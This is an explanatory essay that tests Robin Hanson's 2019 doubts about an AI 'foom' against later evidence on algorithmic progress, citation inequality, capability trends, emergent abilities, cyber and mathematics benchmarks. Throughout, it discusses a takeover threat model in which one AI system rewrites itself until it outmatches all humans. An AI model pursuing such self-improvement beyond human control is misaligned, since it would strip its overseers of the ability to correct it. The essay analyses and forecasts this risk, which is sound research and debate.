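# Robin Hanson's 2019 doubts about a sudden AI takeoff, checked against the evidence since

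## What Hanson claimed in 2019 and what he said would change his mind

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued against the idea of an AI "foom". People in the field use the word for a very fast rise in the ability of one AI system or project, usually through self-improvement, that leaves everyone else far behind. The best-known defender of the idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The two shared a blog when they began arguing about foom in 2008, and MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* in 2013.

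On 5 September 2019, Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, asked Hanson whether people should already be putting serious effort into the risks of advanced AI. His answer, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), was mostly no. He argued that people will know more later and can save their resources until then. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to start a field studying nuclear war.

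Hanson recognised foom as the exception. If powerful AI appears at one place and time, fully formed and beyond anyone's influence, all the useful work has to be done before then, and because nobody knows the date, it has to start now. Hanson thought this reasoning was sound for anyone who accepts the scenario, but he considered the scenario unlikely. He gave no numerical probability, though he said it "wasn't a zero probability scenario", and he complained that Yudkowsky and others rated its probability too high.

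### Four claims

That judgement rests on four claims that are easy to confuse. One is that AI progress is not very lumpy. Lumpiness is how much of total progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones.

Hanson also claimed that no single project will leap far ahead of the rest. In a March 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he, like Yudkowsky, expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers. But he expects the change to spread across the world, while Yudkowsky expects it to be local, meaning confined to one system, team or company. So they disagree less about how fast the change will be than about where it will happen. The only main reason Hanson could see to expect local progress was that AI advances might be unusually lumpy, in which case a team that found a big enough advance might jump well ahead of its rivals.

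Hanson's third claim is that intelligence consists of many tools, most of them useful for a limited range of jobs, with no simple essence to discover. He suggested that brains may be like a 100,000-line program that spends 90% of its time running 100 of those lines. Someone can understand those 100 lines and still be far from understanding the program. He also doubted that the human brain has some architectural feature that chimpanzees lack. On his reading of the research, modest improvements in watching, imitating, controlling the hands and speaking carried our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could accumulate culture. Evidence of a large difference between human and chimpanzee brain architecture would have shifted his view.

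Finally, Hanson claimed that human-level AI is probably a century away, perhaps several. Bergal (2019), in a short summary of the conversation, attributed much of Hanson's disagreement with people who worry about AI risk to this estimate, since AI researchers tended to say about 50 years.

### Why he expected small steps

Hanson's most concrete evidence was citation counts. He reasoned that if some fields advanced by giant leaps, a few papers in those fields should collect an outsized share of the citations. In the 2018 post he quoted a paper from the journal *Science* that divided each article's citations by the average for its discipline and year. After that adjustment, most disciplines follow the same curve, in which many articles get few citations and a few get many. This holds even for mathematics, despite its handful of famous theorems.

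Hanson acknowledged that citation curves might match across fields only because of how academics cite. If citations depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, the curves would match however lumpy progress was in each field. He thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence before he believed it.

For innovation outside universities, Hanson relied on general innovation research, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements and a little from occasional big ones. He recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, measured by speed or energy efficiency. Progress was uneven, but the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total improvement. Big ideas also tend to need many smaller ideas before they work, which spreads out their effect.

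Hanson counted earlier AI booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, each with demonstrations that astonished people at the time. In an older post, quoted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*, he wrote that each boom brought loud predictions of mass unemployment, while machines kept displacing workers at a slow and steady rate.

The awkward case was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Hanson conceded that it was a lump, but one within the range of the previous 70 years of computing. A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend on the same measure would predict, often stated as years of progress gained at once. Whether AlphaGo was one depends on the measure. Hanson remembered a blog post in which AlphaGo was off trend when plotted against time but on trend when plotted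 against compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in operations (FLOP). A jump on the compute plot would have suggested sudden algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same performance with less compute. There was no such jump, so on this account the developers had mostly used more compute.

### The two-hundred-year example

Lumpiness matters so much to Hanson because it affects how likely human-level AI is to arrive unexpectedly early. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If human-level AI arrives in a single lump, with the same chance each year, that chance is 0.5% a year, or about 5% over ten years (1 − 0.995¹⁰). Hanson agreed that odds like these would justify doing something now.

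Now suppose human-level AI is the sum of a great many small steps, with the same 200-year average. Good and bad luck average out, so the total time varies by perhaps 10%, or 20 years. If 20 years is one standard deviation, arrival within the next decade would be at least nine and a half standard deviations early, and the chance of that is practically nil.

Hanson's argument can tolerate a fair amount of lumpiness. If two lumps must come one after the other, each after a random wait that averages a century, the chance of getting both within ten years is 1 − 1.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.5%. That is a tenth of the chance with one lump and the same average total wait of two centuries. With three lumps and the same total, the chance is about 0.05%. Reducing the spread to 10% of the average takes about a hundred equal steps, but far fewer provide most of the protection against an early surprise.

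The argument is much more sensitive to the starting point. The calculations above all assume that none of the hundred steps has been taken. If researchers have already taken 99 of them, the average remaining wait is two years, however smooth the process has been. Hanson acknowledged that someone with no idea how close we are is back to something like a random date, but he argued that we do have some idea. If the field has needed many decades to get halfway, he reasoned, it is very unlikely to cover the other half in five years. He also said that experienced researchers, who know how many simplifying assumptions lie behind a success like AlphaGo, pretty uniformly said they were not close.

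Hanson's long average came from a projection he made in 2012. He took AI practitioners' own estimates of how far their specialities had come and extended them at past rates, which gave at least a century. He trusted these estimates more than researchers' direct forecasts, which contradict each other. Researchers gave dates about twice as far off when asked when most people will lose their jobs to machines as when asked when computers would be able to do almost everything. Hanson's explanation was that people forget the messy details when they think about something distant and abstract, but can't forget them after staring at one problem for 20 years. He said himself that the projection holds only while the tools, people and incentives stay roughly the same. Low lumpiness doesn't guarantee that, because many small steps can come faster and faster.

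### What would change his mind

Hanson named several kinds of evidence that would count against him, some in the 2018 post and some in the interview.

- Two big lumps in a row would be much stronger evidence than one.
- Citations in recent machine learning could turn out far more unequal than in other fields.
- Someone could show that a better architecture, the overall design of a system, improves performance by a factor of 10 or 100, where a gain of 10% would leave his view intact.
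- AI results could run ahead of trend even after one allows for the compute behind them.
- The pattern of job automation in the United States could change, after some 20 years in which the same mundane features of jobs had predicted which ones machines took over.

Only the architecture test directly addresses whether one project can get far ahead of the others. Hanson said that if a new design is 100 times better, whoever finds it is suddenly 100 times better than everyone else. The automation test is the weakest of the five as a check on foom. It uses O*NET, a database in which raters score about 800 types of job for how automated they are. Hanson said that it tracks AI's actual effects and would miss extreme possibilities. A sudden takeoff might not show up in the database until it was too late.

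### Yudkowsky's reply and other objections

That worry about timing is Yudkowsky's. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. It discarded everything humans had worked out about Go and still quickly became a better player. Yudkowsky concluded that you don't even need self-improvement to get something that looks like foom. Hanson answered that one large research gain, like one large earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of how such events are distributed. Yudkowsky then asked on Sam Harris's podcast what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson responded with the citation test.

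Both have a point. One case shows little about how the sizes of advances are distributed, and Go, with its fixed rules and clear winner, is much less messy than what Hanson means by intelligence. But a theory about the typical size of advances is also a poor guide to the rare one that matters most, and if that one comes last, no record of earlier advances will contain it. MIRI still uses the Go example. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, point out that Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best within a year.

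The fullest response to the interview was *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, published in November 2019 by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He challenged the citation evidence with two examples. The Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, went unproved for a century until Grigori Perelman, working alone, announced a proof in 2002. Perelman had built on ideas from the 1980s, but until he finished, no one could tell whether those ideas led anywhere. The Wright brothers' aeroplane surprised people in much the same way. Citations in mathematics and engineering still follow the usual curve, so the curve is compatible with sudden private successes. This seems right, and it seriously weakens the citation test, because the results could match Hanson's prediction exactly even if foom is possible.

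Byrnes also described how small improvements could have a large effect. Version 3 of an AI program might get little out of the world's books, software and computers, while version 4 might suddenly be able to use them all. A reader of Hanson's 2018 post had made a similar point about the first nuclear bomb, where many small improvements added nothing to the explosive yield until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. In Hanson's account of human origins, too, modest changes in the brain crossed a threshold, and the species then took over the planet. Small steps in research do not guarantee small steps in capability, so Hanson's first claim does not establish his second.

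Byrnes made two more objections that don't dispute the claims about lumpiness. He argued that gradual progress could still end in catastrophe if building the technology takes N years and learning to make it safe takes N + 5. He also thought Hanson was far too confident about dates, given that nobody has built such a system and the experts disagree about what building one would require.

### What Hanson has said since

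In May 2022, after large language models had begun to impress people, Hanson (2022) returned to the subject in *Foom Update*. He described foom more narrowly than before, as one initially weak system that rewrites itself within days or weeks until it outmatches all humans and all other computers combined. He still called this possible but unlikely. He saw nothing in the new models that made foom more probable, because they had simple designs, vast numbers of parameters and enormous datasets, and did essentially no self-improvement. He conceded that architecture now seemed to have a "substantial influence" on performance, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. He also noted, as he had not in the 2019 interview, that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against one system pulling far ahead of the rest.

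In 2023 Hanson restated his position at more length. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries". The transition would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He thought a decade was enough time for ordinary testing to catch AI systems that go wrong. He again called foom logically possible and was disappointed that so many people rated it likely. In his view, large parts of the world had taken off together in the earlier transitions to humans, farming and industry.

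Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed that history in the thread *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*. One pointed out that humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in part of East Africa, that industry began with a few million people in Britain, and that both groups went on to dominate everyone else. Another objected that three past transitions are too few to predict the length of a fourth. The first objection is more serious for Hanson because his own best precedents for rapid growth began fairly locally, though the reader who raised it conceded that AI development is more spread out than those were.

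Hanson may have shortened his timeline for human-level AI, which in 2019 was a century or more. An undated episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in which he compares language models with human brains, has a chapter headed "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years". But nearby headings mention a pause in innovation lasting several centuries and human-level AI within the next 1,000 years, so the shorter figure may describe only one of the futures he considered.

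His attention has also moved toward the motives of people who fear AI. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, quotes him as saying that the best single explanation for the disagreement is that some people treat AIs as an alien "other" more than the rest do. Hanson returned to this theme on 25 September 2026 in "Don't Other AIs", a post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Of the twelve posts there between mid-September and late October 2026, it is the only one with AI in its title, and most of the others are about morality and cultural drift. He does not announce a change of mind about foom in any of the titles, which is weak evidence that he has not had one.

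## Experiments and accounts of how much single innovations add

Anyone with enough computers can run a version of Hanson's architecture test by changing a system's design, keeping the rest fixed and measuring the difference. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closest to this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They retrained small language models with older and newer parts to find out which inventions made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first published their results in November 2025 and have since revised them.

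The unit of measurement is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. Researchers usually report it as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function, f(C). The new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with compute C. If f(C) is 2 at every C, the new method halves the compute needed at every scale. If f(C) rises with C, the method helps little with small models and a great deal with large ones.

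### Small parts

Much of the work was ablation, which means removing one component from a system, retraining it and measuring how much worse it gets. The system was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Most current language models use the Transformer design, in which each word can draw directly on all the words before it.

No single component gave a gain as large as 2×. The largest, 1.87×, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. Replacing an older optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, with a modern one gave 1.67×. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, a newer activation function gave 1.17×, and the choice of learning-rate schedule added less than 5%.

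The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a predicted gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain at this small scale was 7.9×. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run far worse than a real Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributed on its own.

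This fits poorly with Hanson's expectation that many small improvements would supply most of the progress. The small improvements these researchers tested added little, even in total.

### Two large changes

The group then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each. Both designs make fewer errors as compute (C) grows, but the Transformer improves faster. After subtracting the error that no model could avoid, the researchers found that the LSTM's error falls as C^(−0.067) and the modern Transformer's as C^(−0.093). These exponents imply that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28), nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. A Transformer without the post-2017 parts had almost the same exponent as the modern one, so those parts help about equally at every scale.

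The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the lower of two performance levels, and 29 times less to reach the higher one. Extending the curves gives a compute saving of about 77× at 2017 levels of compute and 352× at the 2023 level, which the researchers put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The other large change concerns how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. In 2022 the team that built the Chinchilla model found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without training new models, that the switch gave a 3.7× gain at 2023 compute levels. Later researchers traced the 2020 advice to measurement problems, including very small test models, so the gain came from correcting a mistake. It's unclear how many developers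 had followed that advice.

Because gains multiply, their shares must be calculated with logarithms. A gain of 352× accounts for 72% of the 3,360× total (ln 352 ÷ ln 3,360 = 5.86 ÷ 8.12).

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The two large changes together make up 88%. The last row includes a 2× estimate from other papers for "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each word.

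An earlier and much-quoted estimate was larger. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to 231 published systems and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That rate implies a gain of 22,000× from 2014 to 2023, although they saw no gain of even 10,000× in their data. They estimated that the Transformer contributed only 7.2×, with a range of 3.3× to 45.7×, or about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. But their main model assumed that algorithms improve steadily over time and help equally at every scale. Under that assumption, one invention that helps more as compute budgets grow can look like a stream of new inventions.

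The two totals differ by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into units, errors in their fit or a long tail of untested innovations could explain the difference. Hanson's small improvements might be in that tail. But even if small improvements make up the whole missing factor, the two large changes account for about 72% of the logarithm of 22,000.

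### Whether this counts against Hanson

The evidence on the size of single advances conflicts with Hanson's view. The Transformer's gain exceeds the thresholds Hanson set, a factor of 10 at 2017 compute and a factor of 100 at 2023 compute. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of refinement with rare architectural transitions in between, which is close to what Hanson denied.

The argument that a large advance gives its developer a large lead is much weaker. The 352× figure compares the Transformer with an LSTM trained on a 2023 compute budget, which nobody had reason to build. The gain reached that size only because compute kept growing for six years. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, so their rivals could use it before most of the benefit existed.

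A company could, however, keep the next such design to itself instead of publishing it. Gundlach and colleagues also note that such an invention may look modest or even harmful in a small test and still be valuable at scale. That would make the invention harder for rivals with less compute to discover independently.

If new methods bring gains only with more compute, an AI system that rewrites its own software on fixed hardware should improve more slowly than past trends suggest, which would weaken the case for foom. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so most of the progress they measure should be improvement at a given scale. Davidson's numbers are made up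 for illustration, and he asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### How far to trust the numbers

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the results depend heavily on the fitted exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curve at its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the 3,360× total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two large changes still accounted for most of the total throughout that range. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than Transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap between the two architectures.

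Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the 22,000× estimate, discussed an earlier version of the study in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He called the study the most direct evidence that gains depend on scale, but objected that it extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. He also criticized his own estimate, which assumes that every lab has equally good software at any given time. He called this assumption clearly false, and correcting for it could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

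Some evidence for a large jump around 2017 doesn't rely on extending the LSTM curve. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. A gain of tens of times therefore seems fairly well supported, but the 352× figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Reasoning training

The experiments include no innovations after 2023, and the most important one since then may be reasoning training, which teaches a language model to work through long chains of steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in 2024. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much more training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. They fitted a curve relating compute to benchmark scores in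 OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to find the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about 9×. A similar comparison of two of Anthropic's Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×.

Roughly half of the Claude gain came from longer reasoning when the model answers, which takes extra compute every time. The benefit was large in mathematics but close to nothing in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg call their method suspicious in several respects, but they still see fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks.

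Hanson had said that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence than one. The Transformer and reasoning training, seven years apart, are reasonable candidates. The case is not certain because the estimate for reasoning training is so rough, but it is harder to dismiss than AlphaGo Zero was, since both methods apply to a wide range of tasks.

Small gains could still add up to more than large ones if there are enough of them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that frontier companies often find multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and once in a while 10×. It takes about 13 gains of 1.2× to equal one of 10×, and more if they overlap as the ablated components did. This description fits Hanson's view if companies find dozens of small gains for each big one, but Amodei didn't say how many of each they find.

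### Data

Data may offer Hanson better support. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained models on combinations of public model recipes and text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data were worth 12.0× and six years of better model recipes 3.7×. The data improved because people collected more of the web and got better at filtering it, which is the sort of steady, unglamorous work that Hanson expected to dominate.

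These gains also seem to overlap. Multiplied together, the individual gains come to about 44×, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years.

Their starting date leaves out the switch to the Transformer, so their result covers only the years after a lump and can't show that lumps are unimportant. They also warn that small models may benefit more from clean data than large ones do. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, which a small-scale test can't measure. The result also leaves some reason to worry about foom. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could test many such data improvements with simple experiments, so progress made of small steps might speed up a great deal once AI does the research.

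### Compute or algorithms

In the interview, Hanson accepted compute as the explanation for AlphaGo. For language models up to 2023, Ho and colleagues likewise attributed 60–95% of performance gains to scaling compute. Gundlach and colleagues think that part of the remainder also depended on growing compute budgets.

Recent evidence fits this account less well. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 advice the Chinchilla team corrected, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December 2026, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

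Part of the conflict comes from what people measure. Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, and left out everything developers do after pretraining. Kaplan's examples show that this can miss large differences in capability. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss (the standard measure of error in predicting text) but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them but scores only 137.

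Training after pretraining also uses compute, so two models with equal loss did not necessarily use equal compute. But Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models they examined had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, so most of the improvement must have come from the method and the longer thinking it made possible. Hanson said that AI running ahead of trend, after allowing for compute, would count against him, and this is that kind of result.

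Pretraining may also have changed. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. None of the studies of single innovations covers this faster period.

Kaplan's statement does not show how lumpy progress is, because a large algorithmic share could come from one invention or from many. Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, which Kaplan called "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test new methods.

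### The citation test

In 2018, Hanson asked for a comparison of citation inequality in machine learning and in other fields, but no study seems to have made one.

The nearest study is *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It measured how unevenly citations were distributed using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper gets them all. The coefficient was flat until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, then rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before easing slightly. The timing is consistent with a few very large advances beginning to dominate the field, but also with researchers crowding into a fashionable subject, and over half of those who changed subfield did move into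 AI.

*Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) reports average Gini values of 0.67 within academic institutions and 0.58 within journals. Computer science at its peak does not look extraordinary beside these, but the methods differ too much for more than a rough comparison. Lu and colleagues also didn't separate machine learning from the rest of computer science in their citation figures. The rise after 2017 counts mildly against Hanson, who expected recent machine learning to look much like most other fields. His prediction could still be right if citations in those fields were already as unequal, or became so over the same years.

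## Records of AI capability and the claimed jumps

A large invention may not cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. The Transformer's advantage, for example, grew gradually. Hanson's doubts about lumpiness must therefore be checked separately against records of AI capability over time.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, the group that interviewed Hanson, also searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends, including ship size, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and book prices. The researchers extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate.

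Ten events each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate and clearly broke from any plausible extension of the trend. Five more clearly brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. The team found another 48 departures of at least ten years, but the past trends were too unclear for these to be remarkable. The nuclear bomb was one of the ten largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

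The large, clear jumps appeared in 32% of the trends. That is an upper limit for technology in general, because the team chose many trends that people already suspected of jumping. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower estimate of about 4 in 50 technologies, and its author thought even that might be too high.

Large jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in Grace's trends, which fits what Hanson remembered about locomotives. The two AI trends in the collection also support him. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of trend in 2008 stood out. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

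Other patterns in the data fit his view less well. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore signal faster progress to come, though Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking.

She also found that steady progress can produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. Two pilots did this in 1919, travelling about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped even though aeroplanes had not suddenly become faster.

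### A steeper trend since 2024

The research group Epoch AI looked for a recent change of pace in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale
- the "time horizon" calculated by the testing group METR, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time
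- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each record. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can match almost any data it is fitted to, so they fitted each curve to the earlier models only and measured how well it predicted the models of the next six months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the test.

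Progress sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Across the other three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, so the study doesn't show whether AI has moved to a faster steady pace or is still speeding up.

The speed-up may be limited to certain kinds of task, which could explain the WeirdML result. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. The three faster measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reward the model for correct ones. Progress elsewhere may have been slower. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning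 models, which may be too short a period to reveal a speed-up.

A jump raises the level of capability once and leaves the rate of progress unchanged, whereas a steeper slope has no immediate effect but adds more each year. In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

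On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released those first reasoning models, the new trend line stood at 137.3 and the old one at about 132.6. That step equals roughly nine months of progress at the old rate, far less than the ten years Grace required for even a moderate discontinuity. Extending the old line to September 2026 gives a gap of about 20 points, or just over three years of progress at the old rate. More than three quarters of this gap comes from the new line's steeper slope.

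The contrast between 14 points and 6 depends partly on where the earlier trend line begins. Epoch AI starts it at GPT-4 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best non-reasoning model scored only 0.3 points higher. Over the next twelve months the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, nearly as fast as reasoning models improved afterwards. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, but some of the acceleration may have begun before reasoning training and had other causes.

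The newer trend has stayed close to a straight line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI's line, fitted to models released up to June, gives 165 to 166 for September. An AI system that was rapidly improving itself should eventually bend the line upward, and this record shows no such bend. However, the index has no natural unit, so equal steps on it can have very unequal effects in the world.

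### Emergent abilities

A smooth overall index could still hide sudden changes in particular skills. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones, so nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If important abilities appear this way, a smooth record is weak evidence that the next model won't bring a sudden jump.

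Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these jumps result from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces, and counts only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time gives a correct answer 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. As accuracy per token improves, the score for longer answers rises later and more steeply.

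| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer wholly right | Hundred-token answer wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Most of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, were on tasks that used all-or-nothing scoring or multiple-choice questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the same models improved much more smoothly.

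This explains many of the jumps, but they can still matter. One false step invalidates a proof, and a program that almost breaks into a computer has still failed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues accept this objection in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They add that researchers may find the smoother measure only after they have seen the jump, too late for it to serve as a warning.

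Shah and colleagues still find that the evidence favours gradual change. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test chosen because language models did badly on it. In both cases, the better model had used roughly ten times as much training compute as the one before it, or more. They conclude that very large jumps are rare, particularly between models trained with similar amounts of compute. They also cite a later analysis that successfully predicted abilities Wei's group had called emergent.

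This evidence is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, predictions of broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute can be off by up to 20 percentage points, a large error for anyone who needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous. Second, many of the studies change only the model's scale and keep everything else fixed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that new training methods or better supporting software might cause larger jumps, and the ECI's step in September 2024 came from a change in method.

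### Hacking

Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest recent candidate for a jump outside mathematics. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software before others had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

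The ability itself probably did improve here, since the gain appears on several benchmarks, including some that give credit for partial success. But the gain was small by historical standards and seems narrow. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, which Anthropic released in June, was only half a point above the general ECI trend. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute likewise described a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

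In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Claude Mythos is on trend after allowing for its larger size and the time since earlier models. But he thought developers' renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in the trend. Hanson similarly attributed the surprise of AlphaGo to more compute.

The evidence on finding new flaws is much weaker, although the raw numbers look more dramatic. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so much more searching was going on. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and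 judging severity better. METR also found, in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), that databases of flaws that attackers have used grew much less than databases of known flaws.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains its hardest problems. The best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% at launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% by solving the last problem that no AI model had yet solved, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. That score, which OpenAI rounds to 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, is for a revised version of the test, so it is not perfectly comparable with the 2025 score.

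Such a rise doesn't require a jump in ability. In the statistical model behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, the chance of solving a problem follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises past the problem's difficulty. If the Tier 4 problems were all equally hard and ability rose at a constant rate over those 14 months, the score would go from 5% to 18% after three months, 48% after six and 79% after nine. It would rise fastest in the middle of the period even though ability was improving steadily. The real problems vary in difficulty, which should spread the rise over a longer period. The record is therefore good evidence that AI improved at mathematics very quickly, but not that it did so in a single jump.

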